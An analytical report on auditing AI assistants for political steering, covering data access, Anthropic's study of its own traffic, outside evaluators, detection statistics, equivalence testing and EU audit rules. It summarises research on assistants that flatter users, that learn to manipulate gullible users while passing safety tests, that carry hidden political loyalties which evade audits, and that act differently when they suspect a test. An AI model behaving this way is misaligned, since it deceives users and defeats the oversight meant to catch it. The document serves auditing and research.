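Even a request filed in the first week of January might not get a decision until late April. A sensible first request might leave out conversations and ask for dated system prompts, model versions and experiment results. These would raise far fewer privacy concerns, and researchers could combine them with answers they had collected themselves.

### Conversations that users hand over

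Researchers can get conversation records without going through the company or the regulator if users agree to share their chats. The best-known public collection is WildChat, which gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to record and publish their chats. The version released in 2024 contains about a million conversations.

Collections like this allow analyses that no simulated audit could provide. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* breaks down the political messages people send, and Bisbee and colleagues checked whether assistants flatter real users too. But people who use a research website to get free access may not be typical, and those who know strangers will read their chats may avoid politics. WildChat's conversations also took place without the ChatGPT app's memory and system prompt.

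Users can also download their own ChatGPT history and donate it to researchers. This is especially useful because researchers can survey the donors and compare what they read with what they believe. The Princeton audit of 160 people's ChatGPT accounts came close to this, since it captured the effect of real memories, but the researchers supplied the questions. A full donation would include the users' own questions.

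People who donate their chats may delete the embarrassing ones first, and those who let an assistant decide their opinions may be less willing to share theirs. An exported conversation also doesn't normally include the system prompt.

### Anthropic's study of its own traffic

A company can analyse far more conversations than users will donate. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations held on claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, were looking for "disempowerment", by which they mean that a user comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their values.

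They used Clio, a tool that lets language models process the conversations so that researchers can work from summaries:

1. *Screen.* A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims.
2. *Grade.* A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for their potential to distort the user's picture of reality, value judgements or actions. It also rated risk factors such as emotional attachment to the assistant.
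3. *Describe.* The same model wrote a short description of what happened in each relevant conversation.
4. *Group.* Software sorted similar descriptions into clusters, and a model summarised each cluster without quoting anyone at length.

About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. In 0.048 percent of conversations, the model detected signs that a distortion had occurred, such as the user acting on a false belief. Sharma and colleagues regard this as a lower bound, since people may not notice the distortion or mention it to Claude.

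About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with about 5 percent for society and culture and less than 1 percent for software development.

A steering study needs a prevalence estimate like this one, but this one measures something other than steering. Claude most often risked distorting reality by flattering users, sometimes replying "CONFIRMED" to elaborate stories of persecution. Flattery pushes people further in whatever direction they were already going. The grading scheme covers biased information, but not which side the bias favours. If Claude gave everyone a slightly left-leaning answer about immigration, most of those conversations would probably score "none" or "mild". Anthropic could run the same procedure with instructions to grade political slant.

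The accuracy of the grades is also hard to judge. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". Small errors also matter more because severe ratings are so rare. If the model wrongly marked 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the 0.076 percent.

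To look for changes over time, Sharma and colleagues used a different set of conversations, which users had submitted with feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, especially after May 2025. New versions of Claude came out around then, but the people who submit feedback may also have changed, and the researchers don't attribute the rise to any model. A random sample of conversations from each month would have ruled out a change in who submits feedback as an explanation.

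In the user feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up. High satisfaction scores are therefore no evidence that an assistant does not distort its users' judgement.

Privacy restrictions also limited the study to single conversations. A slant that shifts someone's beliefs a little each week would be easier to find if researchers could follow the same account for a year. The researchers published their grading instructions, but outsiders can't run them on Claude's traffic to check the figures.

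### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, both companies began giving outside evaluators access to internal material. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced employee-like access for a six-person team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. METR publishes its own results. Anthropic can't veto the results but can require redactions.

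METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its next major publication, tested those terms. It examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose this and say which conclusions depended on the missing evidence.

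A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full version. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, because the information could help rival developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title, asking to see the full version in confidence by 11 December.

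A report on political slant might need fewer redactions, since little in it would help a rival build a better model. But unpublished system prompts and experiments on users are also non-public information, and outsiders would need these more than anything else to check the conclusion.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the evaluators. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise. The groups publish independently, though OpenAI can redact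 confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Two of the four, Apollo Research and Transluce, have described their terms in some detail in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Subject | Whether models try to subvert their own training or controls | Whether OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation |
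| Publication | Public reports, with the right to explain the limits on its work | Control of its own report, subject to redactions, but nothing about internal-only models |
| Steering of users | Not among its four areas of study | Only through its review of tests for manipulation |

Transluce's pilot is the most relevant to steering. Its staff can read transcripts from OpenAI's training and test runs, but the listed access doesn't include users' chats. They may be able to report whether OpenAI's tests would catch a manipulative model, but not how often ChatGPT manipulates users. Transluce can ask for more access and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body outside OpenAI's management will see the redacted parts.

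Apollo's access has already caused a dispute. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and might have left Apollo unable to reach a firm conclusion. An evaluator with restricted access could truthfully report that it had found no problem, and readers might take this as good news unless the report also described the restrictions.

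### Privacy and possible safeguards

People tell assistants about illnesses, debts and affairs. In Anthropic's study, about 1 conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, so a random sample of 50,000 conversations would include around 170 like this. Deleting names offers limited protection when somebody has described their job, town and divorce.

A secure data room, like those that regulators can require for feed data, makes leaks less likely, but people could still object to a stranger reading their chats. Researchers could intrude less by requesting only conversations about specified political topics, although these may be sensitive for another reason, since European law gives political opinions special protection.

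The company could also run the analysis for researchers. The researchers would write the grading instructions, and the company would apply them to a random sample and release only the totals. Anthropic's study suggests that this is practical for more than a million conversations. But the company would still control the sample and the grading, an arrangement that made researchers uneasy when social media platforms proposed it.

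Some checks would make the results more trustworthy. Researchers could test the grader by having the company mix transcripts with a known slant into the batch. An embedded evaluator could watch the company draw the sample. The company would probably have to withhold very small totals to protect individuals, so a study of small political groups would lose some of its results.

For a study that needs to follow individuals, the company could invite a random sample of users to share their chats with university researchers for a year and answer a monthly survey about policy. Those who accepted wouldn't be entirely typical, but the researchers could compare their age, country and use of the assistant with those of the users who declined. The researchers would also have both the conversations and the opinions of each person, which neither WildChat nor Anthropic's study can offer.

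## Could steering be too rare or too selective for tests to find?

Suppose an auditor reads a random sample of an assistant's conversations and finds nothing wrong. A sceptic can reply that this clears only the conversations the auditor read. The assistant may behave differently on a topic that hardly came up, with an unusual kind of user, or after the auditor leaves. Reading more conversations of the same kind won't settle the argument, because the sceptic can always suppose that the steering happens in conversations the auditor hasn't read.

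### Steering confined to some topics, times or users

Some selective behaviour has already been documented. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study in which major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders around the world. An audit that covered only Democrats and Republicans would miss this. Steering can also be brief. Grok's "white genocide" replies lasted only a few hours, and a change detector could easily miss an episode that short.

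Steering that targets only some users is harder to test for. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models to win approval from simulated users. In a therapy scenario, some users were gullible and gave a thumbs-up when the model encouraged a harmful habit. Even when only 2 percent of users were gullible, the model learnt without instruction to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

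The users were simulated and the scenario wasn't political, so this is evidence that training can produce selective behaviour, not that any product has it. But a small audit could easily miss behaviour that affects only 2 percent of users. An audit of 30 randomly chosen users would have a better-than-even chance of including none of them. The Princeton audit's 160 accounts would include about three on average, too few to change the result much.

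Someone could also build in a bias on purpose. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small open models to favour one politician only in narrow circumstances, then tested whether auditors could discover this by questioning the models. Auditors who didn't know which politician to look for couldn't reliably tell the altered models from ordinary ones. Those who knew found a little more but still missed most of the bias.

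Some models also often write that they might be in a test, which makes their behavior in tests weaker evidence of how they behave in use.

However, occasional steering may not change many minds. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy, but only when the subject came up naturally. It shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, more than ten times as much.

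This is the best evidence so far that covert persuasion in everyday use is weaker than laboratory experiments suggest. But it covers only one policy, and an average over all participants could hide a larger shift among people who raised the subject often. Someone who wanted to influence an election would also care more about undecided voters in a few places than about the average user.

### Ten kinds of hidden intention

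In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) studied how well auditors could recognise covert influence if they came across it. They tested detectors on replies that they already knew did or did not contain it. They use "hidden intentions" to mean covert agendas in a model's replies that can shape what users believe or do, whether somebody planned them or they emerged in training. Their ten categories are strategic vagueness, unearned authority, excessive caution, invented consensus, unsafe computer code, commercial manipulation, political manipulation, mirroring the user's beliefs, emotional manipulation, and disinformation.

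The researchers induced each behaviour in two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama3.2-3B, without retraining them. In the commercial category, for example, the model promoted Mercedes whenever someone asked about cars and otherwise answered normally. In the political category, it promoted far-right views when the subject was immigration. Each category also had a second version with a different topic, such as far-left views on equality. There were 400 prompts per category, 4,000 in total, and about half of the replies contained the hidden intention.

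The simplest detectors were classifiers trained on examples to tell manipulative replies from clean ones. They did very well on the topic they were trained on, but in several categories they missed most of the same kind of manipulation on another topic. They also tended to flag harmless answers that used similar words, such as a factual reply to someone who asked what the far right thinks about immigration.

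Language models did better as judges, especially when told which kind of manipulation to look for. The table gives averages over the ten categories for five of the eleven judges. A false alarm is a clean reply that the judge flagged, and a miss is a manipulative reply that it passed.

| Judge | False alarms, told what to look for | Misses, told what to look for | False alarms, not told | Misses, not told |
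|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 12% | 19% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 18% | 10% | 27% |
| o3 | 10% | 22% | 3% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% | 7% | 66% | 2% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 8% | 15% | 4% | 40% |

Without a specific description of what to look for, o3 missed half of the manipulative replies, while Claude Opus 4 caught nearly all of them but flagged two thirds of the clean ones. Giving the judge all ten definitions at once helped only partly. GPT-4.1 then missed 9 percent but raised false alarms on 29 percent, and o3 still missed a third. All of these models are out of date and current ones may do better, but GPT-5.4 was not clearly better than the older GPT-4.1. When it wasn't told what to look for, it raised fewer false alarms but missed more manipulative replies.

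Some of the false alarms may not be mistakes. A reply meant to be emotionally manipulative could also claim unearned authority, and a judge that flagged the second fault could have that counted as a false alarm. Srivastav and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but it can't explain the faults that judges missed.

The averages also make political manipulation look harder to detect than it was. GPT-4.1 caught 98 percent of those replies whether or not it was told what to look for, and Mistral Medium 3 matched that rate with only 1 percent false alarms, even when it wasn't told. But these replies openly promoted extremist views. When the Center for Information Technology Policy tested real ChatGPT accounts, its judges found that only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice outright recommended how to vote. The slant towards the user's own party seemed to come from what the answers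 emphasised, with no substantial difference in tone or sources. A judge that reliably spots extremism could easily miss this kind of slant.

The researchers also looked for the ten behaviours in publicly available models, using five prompts and three models per category. Every model produced at least one example. Because the researchers designed the prompts to draw the behaviours out, this shows that models can behave this way but not how often they do.

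### When most alarms are false

For a given detector, the rarer steering is, the more likely it is that an alarm is false. Suppose 100 of an assistant's 100,000 conversations are steered, and a detector catches 95 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the rest.

- Of the 100 steered conversations, it flags 95.
- Of the 99,900 clean ones, it flags 4,995.

That makes 5,090 alarms, of which fewer than 2 percent are real. The detector is accurate by most standards, but clean conversations outnumber steered ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on the clean ones produces far more false alarms than there are steered conversations.

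Srivastav and colleagues use the general formula, which comes from Bayes' rule:

share of alarms that are real = (c × π) / (c × π + f × (1 − π))

Here π is the prevalence, *c* the share of steered replies that the detector catches and *f* its false-alarm rate. GPT-4.1's false-alarm rate in the political category was 1 percent when the researchers told it what to look for and 25 percent when they didn't. Putting those rates into the formula gives the following:

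| Prevalence of manipulative replies | Real alarms, judge told what to look for | Real alarms, judge not told |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (about the share in the experiment) | 99% | 80% |
| 10% | 91% | 31% |
| 1% | 49% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.4% |

A company that tests its detector on equal numbers of steered and clean replies could therefore truthfully report that 99 percent of alarms were correct, and then find that 91 percent were false on real traffic.

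This is a serious problem for identifying each steered conversation, but less so for finding out whether the assistant pushes users in one direction, because an auditor can compare totals. Suppose the judge also records which side each flagged reply favours, and its false alarms fall equally on both sides. If all 95 real alarms are for replies that favour the right, there should be about 95 more alarms on that side than on the left. In 100,000 conversations, chance could easily produce a gap that size. In a million conversations, the expected gap grows to 950, about four times what chance would typically produce. The auditor could then be fairly sure that something was wrong without knowing which conversations were steered.

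The weak point is the assumption that the judge's false alarms favour left and right equally. If 51 percent of them favoured the right, that alone would produce a gap of about 1,000. The auditor would need to measure the judge's bias very precisely, for instance by testing it on a large set of replies whose slant is already known.

### What a clean sample rules out

A surgical complication that hasn't happened in *n* operations may still have a rate as high as 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval and works when *n* is more than 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons of the rule in 1995, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*.

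The rule works for conversations too. If 1 in 1,000 replies were steered, the chance that 3,000 random replies would include no steered ones is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 percent. At a higher rate, a clean sample would be even less likely. So if an auditor checks one reply from each of 3,000 random conversations and finds no steering, they can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

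That result is meaningful, and easy to get for anyone with access to live traffic. But at 100 million conversations a day, the volume Sharma and colleagues used for their estimate, a rate just under 1 in 1,000 would still mean almost 100,000 steered conversations every day.

The rule also holds only if the sample reflects real use. If auditors write the 3,000 questions themselves, the limit applies only to questions like theirs. If all the conversations come from one week in March, it applies only to that week. If the conversations come from only 300 people, the sample is less informative than it looks, because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other.

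Even a perfectly random sample provides little evidence about a small topic. If 2 percent of conversations concern immigration, a sample of 3,000 includes about 60 of them, and the rule gives an upper limit of 3/60, or 5 percent. An assistant could slant 1 in 50 of its replies on immigration and still have about a 30 percent chance of passing. To bring the limit down to 1 in 1,000, the auditor needs 3,000 conversations on immigration, which means selecting them by topic or reading about 150,000 random ones. The same arithmetic applies to groups of users, such as undecided voters or people in one state.

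The rule also holds only if reviewers recognise every steered reply. If they notice only a fraction *r* of them, the limit becomes 3/(*n* × *r*). For 3,000 conversations with no steering detected, the limit is 1 in 500 if reviewers notice half of steered replies and 1 in 100 if they notice a tenth. The slant in the Princeton audit was mostly in emphasis, so a tenth may not be too pessimistic for a reviewer who reads each reply on its own.

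The rule also helps check detectors. Several of Srivastav's judges raised no false alarms on the political replies when told what to look for. But only 195 of those replies were clean, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 1.5 percent. If 1 in 1,000 replies were steered, that rate would produce about 15 false alarms for every steered reply. To show that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, a company would have to run it on 30,000 clean replies without a false alarm.

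In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) could forecast from a small test whether a behaviour would appear among up to 1,000 times as many queries. The same query can produce a bad reply on one try and a good one on the next, so they estimated each query's probability of producing the bad reply. The highest probability in a batch rises predictably as the batch gets larger, which let them extrapolate to larger batches. They tried this on behaviours that are easy to recognise in a single reply, such as giving help with dangerous chemicals. Political slant is often harder to recognise that way. A forecast based on one kind of question also probably wouldn't hold for another kind.

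### Looking where ordinary tests don't

*Human review.* In the base-rate example, people could check all 5,090 alarms. At ten minutes each, this would take about 850 hours, or roughly a month for a team of five. If they confirmed 95 percent of the real alarms and cleared 99 percent of the false ones, about 140 alarms would remain, and nearly two thirds of those would be real. So a company with a modest budget may be able to handle even this many false alarms.

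But a second stage can't recover what the first stage missed. Sharma and colleagues report that the screening model in Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations kept almost 90 percent of the conversations that mattered, so the rest never reached the more careful grader. Reviewers should therefore read a random sample of the conversations that the screening model didn't flag. Reviewers will sometimes disagree with each other. Srivastav's three annotators mostly agreed about which replies were politically manipulative, but they agreed less often about which were strategically vague.

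*Tests aimed at plausible motives.* An auditor can ask who would gain from steering a particular assistant. The beneficiary might be the company's owner, a government that regulates the company or a politician it wants to please. For GPT-4.1, knowing what to look for cut false alarms on political replies from 25 percent to 1 percent. Lamerton and Roger suggest comparing how the model treats each suspected beneficiary with how it treats similar people it would not be expected to favour. This would also show whether the model treats one politician specially or is agreeable about all of them.

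But the auditor has to guess who the beneficiary is, and probably the circumstances too. There are soon too many combinations to test, and Lamerton and Roger's auditors found little even when they knew who the politician was. A clean result makes the obvious suspicions less likely to be true but hardly affects the others. It also helps little with unintended steering, which may not benefit anyone.

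*Unannounced sampling of live traffic* is the best answer to the worry that an assistant, or the company behind it, behaves differently during a test. If outsiders can draw conversations from any day without warning, neither has a test period to prepare for. The sample includes unusual users in proportion to their numbers, and a large one makes rare events measurable. For example, Sharma and colleagues estimated that 0.048 percent of conversations showed signs of an actual distortion, with a 95 percent interval from 0.045 to 0.052 percent. That interval covers sampling error but not mistakes by the model that graded the conversations, which are likely to be the larger problem for subtle slant.

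Lamerton and Roger had more success inspecting training data than questioning the models. A language model that read samples of the data picked out some of the planted examples, even when they were a small share of the data. Lamerton and Roger warn that someone more skilled might produce data that pass inspection. A commercial assistant also learns from vastly more text than their small models did. System prompts are short enough for a person to read in full, so a dated archive of them would make it risky to put a partisan instruction in one.

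Inspection works best against deliberate tampering. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the model had no written instruction to target gullible users. It learnt to do so because those users rewarded the behaviour, so an inspector would have had to ask which behaviour the training rewarded and whether some users would reward the wrong thing. Mixing in standard safety training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the models' scores on safety tests, which made those scores less informative.

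A lack of user complaints is weak evidence that an AI assistant isn't steering its users. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues had 233 people consult AI advisers about financial or emotional decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a quarrel with a friend. Some advisers had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option. These advisers raised the share of people who preferred the worse option by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions, yet between 76 and 87 percent of the people they advised called them helpful. A lack of complaints is probably even weaker evidence in politics, where there is often no agreed right answer for a user to check later.

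Employees are better placed to notice deliberate steering, because somebody has to write the instruction or prepare the data, and colleagues may see it. A whistleblower can supply direct evidence of intent, which no audit of replies can, and can tell auditors which topic, politician or week to examine. But a company can't offer its employees' silence as proof that it isn't steering. Only a few people may know about a change to a system prompt, and they may fear for their jobs. If a slant came from the training text without anyone intending it, nobody may know about it.

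## How small an effect must be ruled out, and to what standard?

"No significant effect" is a weaker statement than "no effect larger than three points", because a small study can miss a large effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, notes that researchers often conclude that an effect is absent because their result wasn't significant.

### The equivalence test

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data are hard to reconcile with the assumption that there is no effect. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that there is an effect larger than some limit (Lakens, 2016). If a trial is too small to show anything, an ordinary test therefore leaves the assumption of no effect in place, while an equivalence test leaves open the possibility that the assistant steers its users.

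1. *Fix the limit.* Before collecting data, choose the smallest effect that would matter, such as 3 points in either direction on a 100-point opinion scale.
2. *Compute the interval.* Run the trial and calculate the difference between the groups, with its 90 percent confidence interval.
3. *Compare.* Claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −3 and +3.

The procedure uses a 90 percent interval rather than the usual 95 because it combines two one-sided tests, one against each limit, and each has a 5 percent risk of error. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90 percent interval fits inside the limits. An assistant with a true effect of 3 points or more would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing.

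In the hypothetical trial of immigration opinions, the assistant group averaged one point higher than the search group, and opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points. With a limit of 3 points, the results would be:

| People in each group | 90 percent interval | Significant effect? | Effect of 3 points ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4.8 to 6.8 | No | No |
| 1,000 | −0.8 to 2.8 | No | Yes |
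| 10,000 | 0.4 to 1.6 | Yes | Yes |

The first two studies would both report "no significant effect", but only the second supports a claim that the effect is small.

Drug regulators have used this reasoning for decades. Before they approve a generic medicine, they typically want the 90 percent confidence interval for how much of it reaches the blood to lie between 80 and 125 percent of the amount from the original drug. Psychologists adopted the reasoning later. Lakens, in *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, recalls that they needed a way to interpret failed replications of doubtful findings, such as an experiment in which people seemed to predict the future.

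### How many people a trial needs

For a trial with two groups, or arms, a good approximation is

people per arm = 21.65 ÷ (limit in standard deviations)²

This gives the trial 90 percent power, meaning a 90 percent chance of passing if the assistant has no effect. The 21.65 comes from the width of the interval. With *n* people per arm, the standard error of the difference (its typical chance variation) is √(2/*n*) standard deviations. The interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the estimate, and with no true effect the estimate will fall within 1.645 standard errors of zero 90 percent of the time. The limit must therefore be at least 3.29 standard errors for the interval to fit inside it that often. Solving for *n* gives 2 × 3.29², or 21.65, divided by the square of the limit.

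Halving the limit quadruples the required sample size, because it is inversely proportional to the square of the limit. The table shows the sample sizes for three limits and then adds three complications, one after another.

| Limit (standard deviations) | Limit on the 100-point scale | People per arm, ideal trial | If a fifth drop out | If the groups' use also differs by only 70 points | If ten opinions must also all pass |
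|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 3 points | 1,500 | 1,900 | 3,800 | 6,300 |
| 0.05 | 1.25 points | 8,700 | 10,800 | 22,100 | 36,400 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 points | 54,100 | 67,700 | 138,100 | 227,200 |

About a fifth of participants left the X experiment before the final survey. Recruiting more people restores the sample size but doesn't remove any bias from selective dropout.

Non-compliance shrinks the measured effect. Suppose 90 percent of the people assigned to use the assistant do so, and 20 percent of those assigned not to use it do so anyway. The two groups' use then differs by 70 percentage points, and the measured effect is 70 percent of its true size. This makes it harder for researchers to find an effect in most trials, but it makes an equivalence trial easier for the company to pass, since a true effect of 0.06 would look like 0.042 and could pass a limit of 0.05. The company should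 therefore have to meet a limit that is 30 percent tighter, which roughly doubles the number of people the trial needs.

If a company claims that none of ten opinions moved by more than the limit, all ten tests have to pass. If the ten results were independent, a trial with 90 percent power for each would have only a 35 percent chance of passing them all, even if the assistant had no effect. Raising that chance to 90 percent takes about 1.65 times as many people. A company could hide failed tests by reporting only the opinions that passed, so it needs to list all ten before the trial. It could also combine them into one index, as Gauthier and colleagues did, but an assistant that moved people left on taxes and right on immigration might leave the index unchanged.

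The formula also assumes a true effect of exactly zero, which is unlikely for a product that informs people. If the true effect were 0.025 and the limit 0.05, the ideal trial would need about 27,400 people per arm instead of 8,700.

A trial needs fewer participants if researchers ask for the same opinions before and after people use the assistant, because they can then account for much of the variation between people. When the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.8, the trial needs only 36 percent as many participants as it would without the first survey. But a first survey about immigration may reveal what the study is about, and people who remember their earlier answers may repeat them, which would make the assistant look safer than it is. Gauthier and colleagues asked about policy and current news only at the end.

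### Choosing the limit

Statistics can't determine the limit. *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* calls it the "smallest effect size of interest" and describes several ways to choose one. Adopting a convention is the easiest and probably the worst. Psychologists often call 0.2 standard deviations a small effect, but X's algorithm would have passed under that limit, because the 90 percent interval for the effect of switching it on ended at about 0.19.

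A better way is to work out how many people a shift would move from one side of a question to the other. When the public is evenly split on a yes-or-no question, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations moves nearly 5 percent of people, a shift of 0.05 moves about 2 percent, and a shift of 0.02 moves about 0.8 percent. A shift of 0.02 is half a point on a 100-point scale, which is too little for any user to notice, but if an assistant had 100 million users in one country, it would move about 800,000 of them to the other side.

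No company can show that its assistant could never decide an election, because the limit would have to be too tight for any feasible trial to test. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly 6 million. If every voter there had used the same assistant, it could have reversed the result by switching 269 votes. A trial would need more than 2 billion people in each arm to rule out an effect that small. A regulator who required such proof would in effect ban assistants, and the same standard would ban newspapers and anything else that influences a few hundred voters.

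There is also evidence for a looser limit, because persuasion fades and a tiny monthly effect needn't grow into a large one. In Hackenburg's follow-up, about 40 percent of the effect remained after a month. If 40 percent of any effect survives each month, and a new effect of the same size is added every month, the total levels off at about 1.7 times a single month's effect. If nothing faded, it would reach 12 times after a year.

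But an effect that fades can still matter. The accumulated effect stays at its maximum for as long as people keep using the assistant, and an effect produced in the last week of a campaign has little time to fade before the vote. Whatever remains after the first month may also last. On X, for example, switching off the algorithm didn't undo the effect of switching it on.

Kalla's eight-week study of covert persuasion found a shift of 0.034 standard deviations, which suggests setting the limit below that. A limit of 0.05 could pass an assistant built to secretly push everyone in the same direction with about the same success. A limit of 0.02 would not, at least if the trial had enough power to meet it. That takes 54,000 people per arm even in the ideal case, which is beyond most university budgets but far fewer than the 11.6 million users in Twitter's holdout group. A university trial with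 a limit of 0.05 would still be worth running because it could rule out an effect as large as X's.

Someone outside the company should choose the limit and publish it before the trial, because the company would gain from a loose one. The choice of comparison matters just as much. In the X experiment, the half that switched the algorithm off would easily have passed a limit of 0.12, although the effect in the other half was that large.

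### What auditors and regulators ask for

None of the main rules for feeds and assistants contains a numerical limit on steering, and none requires anyone to measure beliefs.

| Rule | What has to be shown | Usual evidence | Measurement of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 audits | The platform met each of its duties under the Act | Documents, interviews, checks of the interface | Not required |
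| EU AI Act, ban on manipulative techniques | The system distorted behaviour and caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm | Whatever a regulator can gather | Not required |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The developer assessed and limited the risk of harmful manipulation | Tests of the model, chosen by the developer | Allowed but not required |
| US federal procurement | The model is truth-seeking and ideologically neutral | Vendor's documents, sometimes bias tests | Not required |

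The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to pay an outside firm to audit them every year. The European Commission's audit rules call for opinions "with a reasonable level of assurance", an accountants' term for confidence that is high but not absolute, with no percentage attached. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, point out that the evidence must be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but that the Act sets no threshold for how much is enough.

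*X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, an audit by the accounting firm BDO, covers August 2024 to June 2025. To check the rules on recommender systems in Article 27, BDO questioned staff, read the terms of service and public documentation, and confirmed that users could choose between the "For You" and "Following" tabs. It gave X a "positive" opinion on all three parts of the article. That opinion may be correct, because Article 27 is about explaining the feed and offering a choice. But these steps could not have detected an effect like the one Gauthier and colleagues measured in 2023.

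Articles 34 and 35 are more relevant to steering because they require platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and civic discourse. BDO gave no opinion on their main provisions because the Commission was already investigating X over them, which made its overall opinion negative. In the previous round, auditors mostly checked that platforms had a documented process for assessing risk and had linked each risk to a countermeasure, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). X was the only company to get a negative opinion on these two articles in that round, and it then replaced its auditor, FTI Consulting, with BDO.

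Solarova's team compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found that TikTok got negative conclusions where its auditors admitted limits to their evidence, while other platforms got positive conclusions on claims with little supporting data. KPMG, which audited TikTok, admitted that it couldn't tell whether users' choices had properly altered the recommendations throughout the period, because it lacked evidence on all the changes to the system. Auditors will not volunteer their doubts if they are rewarded for sounding certain. Solarova and her colleagues, including Pecher, who ran a test with simulated users on TikTok, recommend adding such tests to audits. These tests would be a clear improvement, but they would still measure only what a feed shows people.

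Audit opinions have become more favourable. KPMG (2026) counts 79 percent of conclusions in the second round as positive, up from 72 percent, and 6 percent as negative, down from 11. It's hard to tell how much of this reflects better platforms, because the results depend on which firm does the audit and how it defines the terms, as the Knight-Georgetown Institute argues about the first round's audits of recommender systems. The overall opinions can also make services look worse than they are. Google's services met 331 of 352 obligations in the second round, but a single negative conclusion makes a service's overall opinion negative.

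The 2026 reports are still coming out. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, warn that the documents don't address whether companies are keeping users safe. Auditors can be strict about a specific duty. For example, FTI has just rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026), this round also covers the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation, which brings the audits somewhat closer to politics.

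The Commission can go further than the auditors. In November 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed breached the Act through a "rabbit hole effect" of repeated videos about sadness, isolation or body image (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that TikTok allegedly failed to assess this risk properly or do enough to reduce it. By the same reasoning, when ChatGPT's duties begin in January 2027, the Commission might fault OpenAI for never having studied whether its search function shifts political opinion, without having to prove that it does.

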